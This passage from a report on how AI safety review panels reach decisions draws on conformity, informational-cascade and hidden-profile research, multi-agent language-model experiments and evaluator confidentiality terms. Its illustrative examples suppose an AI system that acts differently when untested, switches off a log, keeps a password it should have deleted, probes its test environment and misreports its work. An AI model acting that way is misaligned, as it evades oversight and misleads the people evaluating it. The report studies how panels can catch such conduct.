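Franzen and Mader also asked political questions, with the confederates all answering yes or all answering no. When asked whether trade unions should have more power in Switzerland, 72% of participants said yes if the confederates did, compared with 29% if the confederates said no. The average gap over five questions was 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader compare this gap with the error rate for lines, but it combines the effects of two opposing majorities. Nobody answered without a majority, so the experiment didn't measure each effect separately, but each was probably smaller than 38 points. The experiment recorded only what people said aloud, on questions that many of them had rarely thought about.

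Specialists judging AI systems know far more about their subject than these participants knew about unions, which should make them harder to sway. But the difficulty of the questions they face should make them easier to sway. In Bond and Smith's American studies, people conformed more when the lines were closer in length, and Deutsch and Gerard's students made more errors when they had to judge from memory. Deutsch and Gerard added, but could not test, the qualification that people who see that everyone finds a question hard should trust the others' answers no more than their own. On AI safety, a colleague's confident tone can hide how hard he found the question.

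### How reasonable people lock into a wrong answer

Informational influence alone can lead a panel to the wrong conclusion, even if no member fears another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen. In an informational cascade, people do best to copy those who acted before them whatever their own evidence suggests, so their choices give no new information to those who follow.

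Suppose the members of a panel say in turn whether a system is safe, and at the start it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each member has private evidence, such as the result of a test she ran herself, that is right two times in three. Evidence pointing to "safe" is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is not, so it doubles the odds that the system is safe.

The first speaker follows her sign. If the second speaker's sign agrees, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two signs cancel out, and he goes with his own. Suppose both say "safe", but the third speaker's sign points to "unsafe". She can work out that both their signs pointed to "safe", which makes the odds 4:1 in favour. Her own sign halves the odds to 2:1, so she still says "safe", which is right given what she knows.

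The fourth speaker learns nothing from her answer, because she would have said "safe" whatever her sign. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position she was in.

The first two speakers both have correct signs with probability 4/9 and both have wrong ones with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, and the third speaker is in the same position as the first. When the group locks in, it is therefore wrong one time in five, and adding speakers makes a lock-in more likely without making it more accurate.

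| Panel members | Majority wrong if all vote at once | Majority wrong if they speak in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 21% | 23% |
| 9 | 14% | 21% |
| 25 | 4% | 20% |

A panel of 25 people who speak in turn does about as well as five people who vote at once. If the first two speakers are both wrong, on average about 15 of the other 23 members will have evidence for the right answer, but that evidence will not affect the panel's verdict.

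The result depends on several assumptions. The members' signs are independent and equally reliable, and everyone knows how reliable they are. Each member hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, gives one of two answers, never revises it, and cares only about being right herself. Everyone reasons correctly and expects the others to. The result also depends on how ties are broken. Bikhchandani and colleagues have a member with evenly balanced evidence toss a coin, and with signs this reliable the group locks into the wrong answer two times in seven.

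The assumption of independent signs makes the simultaneous vote look more accurate than it would be on a real panel, where members often work from the same file. Other assumptions make speaking in turn look worse than it has to be. If each speaker reports her sign along with her verdict, the last speaker has all 25 signs and is wrong only 4% of the time, the same as the simultaneous vote. A wider choice of answers also helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a proof that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behaviour generally converges on the right action. A panel whose members each state a probability that the system is safe should therefore be less prone to lock in than one whose members say only "safe" or "unsafe".

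People who trust their own signs a little more than they should would also make the group more accurate, because they would sometimes speak against the cascade and give the next speaker something to learn from.

The order of speakers can also make a panel less accurate. Suppose the first speaker is a respected expert who is right three times in four, while everyone else is right two times in three. Even if the second speaker's own evidence points the other way, the combined odds (3:1 from the expert and 1:2 from his own evidence) are still 3:2 in favour of the expert's view. He therefore follows the expert, and so does everyone after him. The panel is wrong a quarter of the time, but without the expert it would be wrong only a fifth of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a group may do better if its best-informed members decide last.

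Cascades are also fragile, because so little evidence supports them. In a simulated queue of a thousand people, each with a sign that was right three times in four, the group ended up with the right answer 81% of the time. That rose to 98% when about ten further signs became public along the way. An independent test result published halfway through a panel's work could correct its members in the same way, if they are willing to reopen the question.

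People in a cascade say what they think rather than hiding an opinion to please others. The third speaker thinks that the system is probably safe, so she would still vote "safe" in a secret ballot held after she had heard the first two. A later section examines voting records from drug regulation, which offer some evidence on whether real committee members follow earlier voters in this way.

### When everyone doubts and nobody says so

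Members draw conclusions from what others say in a cascade, but they can also draw them from silence. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view, but each believes the others do not, so nobody voices it. Each member of a panel might have a doubt, for example, but take the others' silence for confidence. Schanck described this in 1932, and Janis's illusion of unanimity is closely related.

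In his interviews, Asch found some students' reactions "disquieting" because they took their difference from the majority as a sign of some general defect in themselves, which they had to hide at all costs. Panel members may start hiding their disagreement in the same way. The majority in Asch's experiment at least appeared to disagree with the students, but a panel may have no such majority, because other members may be hiding the same view.

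The ten-member panel shows how a member can talk herself out of a sound doubt when her nine colleagues say nothing. On that panel, a member is four times as likely to have a doubt if the system is unsafe (0.4 against 0.1), so a member who started at even odds and now has a doubt should put the odds at 4:1 that it is unsafe.

If she believes that her colleagues would all voice any doubt they had, their silence is 38 times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. That outweighs her own doubt and leaves her 91% confident that the system is safe. But if they actually voice only one doubt in four, their silence is only about twice as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and she should still think the system is about twice as likely to be unsafe as safe.

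She may wrongly assume that she alone is holding back while everyone else is being frank, and each of the other doubters may be making the same mistake. Normative influence keeps the first doubt out of the discussion, and everyone else then takes the silence as evidence of agreement. A panel can become unanimous this way even if half its members arrived with doubts, and by the end some of them will really have lost those doubts.

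One member who speaks up can break the silence, much as one ally freed most of Asch's students, because the others learn that someone else has doubts. But the first person to speak still has to do so believing that she is alone. A count of members' private doubts would spare her that, if the panel takes it before anyone has been persuaded by the others' silence.

### Learning or yielding

Suppose a researcher on an AI safety panel objects that the system's good test results may show only that it can tell when it is being tested. Three senior colleagues then say they are satisfied with the results, and she withdraws her objection. They may have persuaded her, or she may just be going along with them.

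Whether she should defer depends first on what the three said. If one explained that the developer had repeated the tests after removing every cue the system could use, and had got the same results, he answered her objection. If they gave only their verdicts, she might still be right to defer, depending on how they reached them. Suppose that each of the four is right two times in three. If the three colleagues examined the evidence separately, their agreement gives odds of 8:1 in favour of the tests, and her contrary judgement reduces that to 4:1. If the second and third simply agreed with the first, the three together give odds of only 2:1. Her own judgement cancels that out, so she has no reason to withdraw her objection. To find out, she would need to ask each of them what he had looked at, which is awkward to ask senior people, particularly if they might one day review her grant applications.

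The obvious next step is to ask her in confidence. If she tells an outsider the same evening that the tests still worry her, she went along without being persuaded. If she says they no longer do, it is still unclear whether evidence persuaded her, because she may have mistaken three speakers' confidence for evidence. Her own account of why she changed does not help much either, since all the students who gave way in Asch's experiments underestimated how often they had done so.

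A better test is whether she can name a fact or argument that she lacked in the morning. Someone who has learned something usually can, and can also say what would make her object again. If the developer later admits that some cues had remained in the repeated tests, a researcher persuaded by those tests should raise her objection again. If she doesn't, something else was probably keeping her quiet.

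It would also help to know whether the same argument would have persuaded her in an unsigned note. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) came close to that comparison in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, an experiment with 58 people. Some participants read information that contradicted their opinion on a local political issue, and others discussed the issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Franzen and Mader report that 8% of the readers changed their opinion, against 38% of those who discussed the issue. Some of that difference is surely due to pressure, but people in a discussion also hear more arguments and can ask questions, so the experiment cannot show how much pressure contributed. The sample was small, and nobody's professional standing was at stake.

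The researcher will often have been partly persuaded and partly going along, since the two influences commonly occur together, as Deutsch and Gerard observed. The panel does not have to determine her motives, because it can keep her reasons for disagreeing even when she gives up her verdict. She can say that her colleagues are probably right, but that nobody has yet explained why the system behaved differently when it had no sign that anyone was testing it. Some of Asch's students similarly came to believe that the majority was right, but kept reporting the line they saw because they thought that was their job.

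## Hidden profiles: evidence that only one member holds

A panel can clear a dangerous system even when nobody is afraid or deferring to others, because each member holds a different part of the evidence against it and no part looks serious alone. Unlike the researcher who withdrew her objection, these members don't know they have grounds for one.

Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, in which the facts each member holds favour the worse option but the pooled facts favour the better one. Each fact that would change the verdict is unshared information, known to only one member when discussion begins.

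### Seven warnings and four reassurances

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the idea with an example in which three people choose between two options using eleven equally convincing facts. The example works just as well if three experts must decide whether an AI system is safe to release. All of them know four reassuring facts: the system passed the developer's benchmarks, it refused dangerous requests, a security audit found nothing serious, and an earlier version ran for a year without an accident. The other seven facts point to danger. All three experts know one of these, that the system sometimes misreports its own work. Each of the other six is known to only one expert.

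| Expert | Reassuring facts | Shared warning | Warnings that only this expert knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4 | 1 | The system behaved differently in her laboratory when no test was running; it once switched off a log |
| Security specialist | 4 | 1 | It kept a password that it should have deleted; it probed the edges of its test environment |
| Statistician | 4 | 1 | The developer left failed runs out of its averages; some test questions had appeared in the training data |

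Each expert counts three warnings against four reassurances and leans towards "safe". A vote now would be unanimous, even by secret ballot. If they shared all their evidence, they would count seven warnings against the same four reassurances and lean the other way.

Incomplete knowledge causes this only when the evidence that everyone has points one way and the evidence scattered among the members points the other. If instead all three knew four of the warnings and each knew one more, each would count five against four. They would start with a weak but correct preference, and every unshared fact that came up would strengthen it. An AI panel is exposed to the harmful kind of split because the developer writes most of the file that everyone reads, while awkward observations are more likely to come from a member's own work.

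### The 1985 experiment

Stasser and Titus tested the idea on 228 students at Miami University in Ohio. The students met in groups of four as a mock political caucus and chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate came with 16 facts, such as his hobbies, his grades and his views on visiting hours in the dormitories. All three candidates had four unattractive facts. Candidate A also had eight attractive facts and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four attractive and eight neutral. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, and those ratings were the only basis for calling A the best candidate.

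In the full-information condition, every member read all the facts about every candidate. In the other conditions, each member read ten facts about each candidate, eight that everyone had and two that nobody else in the group had. The experimenters arranged the sheets so that each member saw only two of A's eight attractive facts but all four of his unattractive ones. In the consensus condition, every sheet made B look best. In the conflict condition, two members' sheets made B look best and the other two made C look best.

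The experimenters warned the students that other group members might have information they lacked. The students privately chose a candidate, handed in their sheets, and discussed the candidates from memory until they agreed. They then privately stated their own preferences again.

| Condition | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A after it | Groups choosing A | Groups choosing B |
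|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 67% | 85% | 83% | 11% |
| Consensus | 25% | 20% | 24% | 71% |
| Conflict | 21% | 17% | 12% | 53% |

Discussion helped the fully informed groups. It could have helped the other groups far more, because their members could have told each other about six further points in A's favour, but support for A fell slightly.

The conflict groups did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to bring out more facts. All seven groups that chose A despite the partial sheets included at least two members who already preferred him. Across all conditions, when a majority favoured one candidate at the start, the group chose that candidate in 30 of 31 cases. After the discussion, members with partial sheets remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but hardly any more of his bad points, which their colleagues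 could have told them.

The students had little reason to care who won, and a third of those who read all the facts did not initially prefer A, so not everyone gave the facts the same weight. But the comparison between conditions is still sound, because groups in every condition had the same facts between them.

### Why common facts crowd out the others

Stasser and Titus attribute the result to what they call biased sampling. Members mention only some of what they know, and a fact that many members know has more chances to come up. If each member who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, then a fact that n members know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

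On a panel of ten with p = 0.3, a benchmark result that all ten have read comes up with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, while something the engineer saw in her own laboratory comes up 30% of the time. On average three members mention the benchmark, so it also gets about ten times as much attention. Adding members to the panel makes the benchmark even more likely to come up, but it helps the engineer's observation only if a newcomer has seen the same thing. The chance that someone mentions her observation rises to 51% if two members know about it and 66% if three do.

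Suppose each of the three experts adds what she hears to what she already knows, and objects only if the warnings then outnumber the reassurances. By the same arithmetic, if they mention each fact with probability 0.3 in an ordinary conversation, a majority will object only 32% of the time. If the chair questions them closely enough that they mention each fact with probability 0.6, a majority will object 85% of the time.

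Even those figures are probably too hopeful, because they are calculated as if members mention warnings as readily as reassurances. Stasser and Titus argue that people more easily recall facts that support the view they already hold, and that members are customarily expected to argue for their own side. All three experts start out leaning towards "safe", so they are least likely to bring up the warnings.

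Common facts also count for more once someone has mentioned them. Other members can confirm them, which makes them seem more accurate and relevant. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes that people also fail to correct for repetition, so an argument they have heard three times carries more weight than it should. Members seem to think better of a colleague who tells them something they already know, so a junior member may need to build credibility by repeating familiar facts before she risks mentioning something only she has seen.

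### How large the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. Larger groups typically talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on facts that every member already had, but they did not reliably make better decisions.

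A second meta-analysis, of 20 publications, looked only at what groups talk about. Groups discussed shared facts more than unshared ones, but the bias was smaller than expected. It was smaller still when groups had few options or less than 30 minutes to talk. It was also smaller in hidden-profile tasks than in tasks where the options were equally attractive. A panel choosing between "safe" and "not safe" has few options, which may reduce the bias, but it will usually deliberate for much longer than half an hour.

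The sampling explanation has trouble accounting for these two results. Groups do very badly on hidden profiles, even though their discussion is less lopsided than on other tasks. Something besides lopsided discussion must also go wrong, either after members have heard the facts or before they can report them.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's 2009 meta-analysis, *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, combined 72 studies. Across 25 of them, teams that discussed more unshared information performed better, with a correlation of 0.50. Teams also shared more when their members resembled each other and when more of them could have solved the problem alone, so the teams with the most to gain from sharing do the least of it. This is a problem for sponsors who pick members for their different specialities and then leave the discussion unstructured.

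### Forgetting the facts

The students in the 1985 experiment had to give back their sheets before they talked. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (2009), Lightle, Kagel and Arkes examined how much of the failure was due to bad memory. They repeated the design with 24 students, replaced the descriptions with ratings, and paid each member a dollar for every positive rating of the candidate their group chose, less 50 cents for every negative one. All 12 group decisions were right when members could keep their notes, compared with 2 out of 18 when they had to rely on memory. The decisions from memory came first, so practice may explain a little of the gap.

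Even an honest group will fail if its members have poor memories. Candidate A has eight positive ratings, all unshared, and four negative ones that everybody read. Candidate B has four shared positive ratings and four unshared negative ones. If each member remembers a rating with probability p and reports everything she remembers, an unshared rating reaches the group with probability p and a shared one with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)⁴. On average, the group will value A at 8p − 2q dollars and B at 4q − 2p. It will value A more than B only if 10p is greater than 6q, which requires p to be above 0.58.

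The students remembered 33% of what they had read. At that rate of recall, A would seem to be worth about $1.05 and B about $2.54, although A is worth $6 and B $2 when all the facts are counted. Members who concealed nothing and weighed everything correctly would still choose B.

Lightle and colleagues then made the task easier, with seven ratings for each candidate instead of sixteen. Members now remembered 85% of their facts, and the model predicted that groups would find the best candidate 78% of the time. They found him in 14 of 40 cases (35%). Much of the shortfall came from facts that members remembered wrongly, about 13% of the total. Groups corrected 88% of the mistakes about common facts, but nobody could correct a mistake about a fact that only one member had read. Lightle and colleagues estimate that groups would have succeeded 67% of the time if they had been able to correct those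 mistakes equally often. Discussion therefore mainly corrects errors in the common evidence, which is the misleading part of a hidden profile.

They conclude that most of the failure comes from the structure of the problem, and that groups discuss and decide better than earlier researchers thought. In the easier task, 93% of groups chose the candidate who scored best, or tied for best, on the list of facts they had drawn up together.

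Members of a real panel keep their files, so forgetting should hurt them less. But the engineer's observation may exist only in her memory or in a rough notebook, so her colleagues can't confirm it and have a fair reason to give it less weight. Lightle and colleagues suggest having more than one person examine the same evidence. On an AI panel, a second member could rerun the engineer's test before the panel discusses it. If the observation holds up, two members know about it, which makes it more credible and more likely to come up in discussion.

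### Hearing the facts and discounting them

Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested people individually rather than in groups. Participants read part of the information about some job candidates, then a record of an invented discussion that included all of it. When the initial information was misleading, most participants still failed to identify the best candidate. They rated facts that supported their first choice as better in quality than facts against it.

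The invented discussion could have caused this, because other members in it confirmed the misleading facts. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, therefore ran two further experiments. In one, some participants began with a preference for candidate C, while the facts that the invented members confirmed favoured B and the full set favoured A. Of these participants, 58% stayed with C, so for most of them the first preference outweighed both the other members' confirmation and the full evidence.

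In the other experiment, people read three lists of facts instead of a discussion. Some read one list, chose a candidate, and then received the other two lists to study for as long as they liked. Only 25% of them ended up with the best candidate, compared with 78% of people who received the same three lists at once and made no early choice. The groups were small, with 16 and 18 people, but the gap is very wide. The labels may partly explain it, since the early choosers' first list was called "your information" and people tend to value their own information more.

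Faulmüller and colleagues also applied the 25% rate to groups of three that shared every fact. If the majority decided, about 16% of such groups would find the best candidate. If one member who saw the answer could always convince the others, 58% would, which still leaves about two groups in five with the wrong answer. Of the 15 real groups in the experiment, which had to discuss the same lists, one found the best candidate.

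People can do this without defending their pride. They look harder at a fact that contradicts what they already think than at one that fits, and anyone who looks hard at a fact will usually find something wrong with it. An expert who finds the developer's results convincing may apply sound scientific scepticism to the engineer's observation and none to the benchmark.

Lightle's groups, with all their notes in front of them, never failed, while Faulmüller's well-informed individuals usually did. This is probably because the two studies used different kinds of facts. In Lightle's game, a positive rating was worth a dollar regardless of how much a student liked the candidate it helped, so students had no reason to discount it. Faulmüller's participants read that one candidate was helpful to others and another allowed no interruptions in lectures, and had to decide for themselves how much that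 mattered. Evidence about an AI system mostly requires the same kind of judgment, since there is no set rule for how many passed benchmarks offset one disabled log.

If members mainly fail to share, the chair can ask each of them in turn what they know that may not be in the file. If they forget or misremember, the panel needs notes and second checks. Neither will do much about discounting, because people who discount facts have already heard them. The remedy for discounting is to pool the facts before anyone forms a verdict. Before the panel asks for a judgement, a secretary could combine each member's observations with the developer's file and send everyone the resulting document. This is close to what the 78% received. Experts who already have public views on AI would gain less from this than students who had never heard of the candidates.

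*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) combines these points in one model. A group beats its best member only if it discusses and processes the facts intensively and without bias. According to the British Psychological Society, members attend less to the facts when a meeting opens with members stating their preferences. Real disagreement within the group helps, though not always, as the 1985 conflict condition shows.

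### Answers that a member can prove

In some problems, such as a sum, a member who sees the answer can show the others that it is right. Psychologists call these intellective tasks. In judgement tasks, such as choosing a student president, no accepted procedure settles the matter. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch measured how strongly discussion favours common facts in each type of task. On a scale where zero means no bias, the bias was 0.86 for judgement tasks, based on only four studies, and 0.62 for intellective tasks.

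A provable answer helps because a single member can use it to overturn a majority. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin listed the conditions for this: the group has enough information, the mistaken members can recognise the right answer, and the member who has it is able and willing to explain it and has time to do so. These conditions don't hold for matters of judgement, and groups instead go by how many members prefer each option, as the 1985 caucuses did.

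Believing that a problem has an answer may also change how people search. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery. Some groups thought they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, and others thought they did not. The hypothesis was that groups expecting to solve the case would keep looking for a decisive clue, while groups expecting only to form an opinion could stop once their members agreed.

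Whether an AI system is safe is a matter of judgement, and a panel that treats it as a calculation will deceive itself. But parts of the question have answers that are easier to check. If the system switches off a log when its inputs indicate that nobody is watching, the engineer can show her colleagues the conditions and let them repeat the test. Nobody could demonstrate in the same way that the system would never do this. A panel could therefore break its question into smaller ones with checkable answers and settle those before making the overall judgement. This would help a member whose evidence can be reproduced far more than one whose warning rests on long experience of similar systems.

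### Groups of language models

Developers now often have several AI agents work on one problem, and a panel might use such a team to read its evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether these teams pool what they know. They built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and ran it on 15 language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice. Only one agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to the west, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.

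Groups of AI agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people, whose success rate rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it. People with all the facts succeeded 60.4% of the time, so discussion closed about half of the gap. For groups of agents based on GPT-4.1, discussion raised the success rate from nearly zero to 23%, compared with 73% with all the facts.

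The agents failed almost entirely because they did not share all their facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Instructing agents to share all their information was much less effective, and GPT-4.1 reached 47% on the three tasks where they tried it. By contrast, in the human studies, people who had every fact still discounted some of them. But this comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those it could solve with all the facts.

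More agents did not help. Discussion added 35 percentage points to accuracy in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven, although the larger groups tried only five tasks each. Twenty rounds of discussion gave worse results than fifteen. *Consilience* (2026) also concludes that extra agents or rounds do not guarantee better reasoning, and adds that a group must work out when its agreement has enough support to stop the discussion.

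A short procedure did help. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Accuracy rose from 4% to 80% for GPT-4.1 and by more than 50 percentage points for two Gemini models. A human panel could use the same procedure, but it would probably gain less because people also discount what they hear. The models Li and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share facts more readily.

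### Language models as facilitators

Other researchers have used a language model to chair groups of people or to assist the chair. Two large trials in 2026 had different results.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city for an international sporting event in an online chat. Some groups had no help. Others had an opening message urging everyone to share information, a sixth person as facilitator, or GPT-4o, which wrote to the group every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and tally pros and cons. GPT-4o got the least active members to contribute more, and groups shared more facts. But no form of facilitation, human or AI, significantly changed the decisions.

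Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose between candidates for a faculty post. Their facilitator, based on GPT-5, sent a message only when it judged that one would help. It could sum up the discussion, prompt a silent member or argue for an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without the facilitator and 56.5% of groups with it. It made no difference whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member in private.

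The tasks may explain the difference between the trials. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so a group that had the ratings could prove the answer by counting. Each member's sheet favoured a different candidate, so groups did not begin with a shared mistake. In Alsobay's trial, the members' sheets favoured the same wrong city, and groups had to judge for themselves how much friendly residents or humid weather should count. A safety panel reading a developer's file is in much the same position as Alsobay's groups.

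Part of Córdova's gain may also have come from agreement itself. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice. Members who received private messages did not share significantly more of the decisive facts than members without help, yet their groups succeeded just as often as those with a shared facilitator. More agreement is welcome in a hiring exercise with a known answer, but on a safety panel it could make a unanimous "safe" easier to reach without making it better supported.

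### Evidence under a confidentiality agreement

So far we have assumed that a member who remembers a fact is free to mention it. A member of an AI panel may not be. The people who know most about a new system's faults are often those to whom the developer has given access, under conditions that may restrict what they can disclose.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out such terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own employees', and compares them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).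 Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These terms are generous compared with having no outside evaluators, and developers have good reasons for some of them, since a report might reveal trade secrets or explain how to exploit a weakness. But the terms tend to produce the pattern that Stasser and Titus designed. Evaluators with different scopes see different evidence. The developer can publish favourable results to everyone, while an unfavourable detail may sit in a redacted paragraph. A delay can have the same effect if the panel votes before the detail is released.

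A fact that a member is not allowed to disclose will not come up in discussion, however skilfully the chair asks. Suppose the security specialist on the panel of three cannot disclose her two warnings, and the members have a 60% chance of mentioning each fact they are free to discuss. The chance that a majority objects falls from 85% to 59%, even though the specialist still votes on everything she knows. If the engineer and the statistician told each other everything, they would still count five warnings against four reassurances and get the right answer. Openness among the other members can therefore make up for one member's silence, but only if the remaining evidence is strong enough.

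The bound member can still give her verdict, but colleagues who lean the other way will find it easy to discount a "not safe" given without reasons. They would be wrong to ignore it, since it may be the only sign of evidence they cannot see.

Government agencies have had this problem with much higher stakes. According to Córdova and colleagues, the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that several agencies each held clues to the plot, but a culture of restricting information kept any of them from putting the clues together.

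Panel members may need only the right to speak in a closed meeting, not the right to publish. A government that commissions a panel could require the developer, as a condition of the review, to let members share confidential information with each other. The panel would then meet in private, and its members would remain bound to secrecy towards everyone else. If the developer refuses, the chair could ask each member whether she holds relevant information that she is not allowed to discuss. The panel would not know what the information was, but its report could state how many members said they held some.

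## Career, funding and reputational pressure on panel members

A panel member who is free to share what she knows may still have good reasons to keep quiet. After the panel reports, she will need a job, a grant or a reference, and the people who can give her one may know what she said. Economists have modelled how such concerns change what experts say, and the voting records of drug committees give some idea of how strongly money influences their members.

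### Wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager who worries about his reputation may copy another manager's investment and ignore what he knows himself. Copying is rational for him, but society loses his information. The model depends on the assumption, stated in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), that able people all see part of the same truth while everyone else sees unrelated noise. Observers therefore take agreement as a sign of ability, and people who make the same mistake share the blame.

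A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the experts in a field are able and half are not, and nobody knows who is who, including the experts themselves. Able experts all read the evidence about an AI system in the same way, and that reading is right three times in four. The others' readings are no more accurate than a coin toss. Two panel members give their verdicts in turn, and later the truth comes out. Peers who take both verdicts as sincere should rate the second member as follows.

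| The second member was | Chance that she is able |
|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the first | 64% |
| Right, and disagreed | 50% |
| Wrong, and agreed | 50% |
| Wrong, and disagreed | 17% |

Her rating suffers no more if she is wrong along with the first member than if she is right alone. If the first member has said "safe" and her own reading is "unsafe", the two readings cancel out, and she thinks the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Dissenting would leave her rating at 50% if she is right and 17% if she is wrong, an average of 33%. Agreeing would leave it at 64% if she is right and 50% if she is wrong, an average of 57%, so she says "safe".

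The second speaker's peers may work out that she always agrees. They then learn nothing from her agreement and her rating stays at 50%, which is still better than the 33% she can expect if she dissents. The panel's sponsor, however, loses information. Two sincere verdicts of "safe" would make it 70% likely that the system is safe, but if the second is a copy, the likelihood stays at 62.5%, the same as after the first verdict alone.

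A member who copies others in an informational cascade believes what she says, but one who conforms to protect her reputation may not, so asking her in private could reveal her doubts. Agreeing with a colleague protects her reputation only if able experts tend to make the same mistakes. If they erred independently, a member who turned out to be wrong would be rated at 33% whatever her colleague had said. Specialists in AI safety read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so their peers probably expect the able ones to agree.

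### A united front

Reputation can distort what outsiders learn even when panel members do not speak in turn, as in a model published in 2007 where they all speak at the same time and all vote at the same time. An earlier version, *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005), similarly assumes that an able member sees the truth, a less able member's view is no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows which kind a member is.

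Suppose two panel members must decide whether to clear a system. Each has a two-thirds chance of being competent, in which case they judge the system correctly, and otherwise they guess. If their views agree, the chance that each is competent rises to 77%. If their views differ, at least one of them must have guessed, and the chance falls to 40%. Both members therefore look more competent if they tell the public they agreed all along, even the one who lost the argument. A former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve described the practice as "argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public". Only 8% of the votes on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee between 1966 and 1996 were dissents.

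Members' wish to look competent can also change the decision. Outsiders who see only that the panel cleared the system infer that both members thought it safe, and rate each at 77%. After a refusal, they rate each at only 61%, because the members may have disagreed. Members who disagree and care enough about their standing will therefore sometimes clear a system that they should refuse. If a system instead goes ahead unless both members vote to stop it, a refusal shows that they agreed, so members who disagree are tempted to refuse.

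In Visser and Swank's model, members who care equally about their reputations tell each other the truth in meetings, because they want the same decision and neither gains from misleading the other. A member with more at stake than the other has a reason to exaggerate. Visser and Swank quote a former regional president of the Federal Reserve, who said that a young colleague with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors less strongly. For a sponsor, the model's main implication is that a frank meeting can still produce a report that hides the disagreement. Publishing transcripts may only move the frank discussion elsewhere. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, argue that members who have to be transparent will hold pre-meetings out of sight.

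Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested the model on 282 people, mostly economics or business students. Pairs of participants chose between a safe option and a risky one, and other participants, the evaluators, rated how likely each member was to have had good information. Some members earned more when their ratings were higher. As the model predicts, evaluators gave higher ratings to pairs that took the risky option. But pairs whose pay depended on ratings did not distort their decisions more often than other pairs.

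After deciding, some members also told the evaluators how confident they were in the decision. Evaluators gave higher ratings to members who expressed more confidence, although in theory they should ignore such statements because everyone has a reason to sound sure. About half of the members whose pay depended on ratings let their statements vary with what they knew, so the statements carried some information. People seem to be more honest than the model assumes, but they also have a reason to sound more certain than they are. The computer drew each member's ability afresh in every round, so a bad rating cost a few euros and had no lasting effect. People on a grant committee remember each other's bad judgments for longer.

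### Money from the companies being judged

The best evidence on financial ties comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on whether new drugs are safe and effective. Many of these experts have advised drug companies, owned shares in them or taken research money from them. After the painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004, critics pointed out that the FDA had waived its conflict-of-interest rules for four of the six members who reviewed the drug in 1999.

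The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) analysed how often members voted for approval, using 5,719 votes on 416 drugs between 1997 and 2012.

| Type of member | With financial ties | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 64.2% | 62.6% |
| Consumer representatives | 69.0% | 55.9% |
| Patient representatives | 85.7% | 68.2% |

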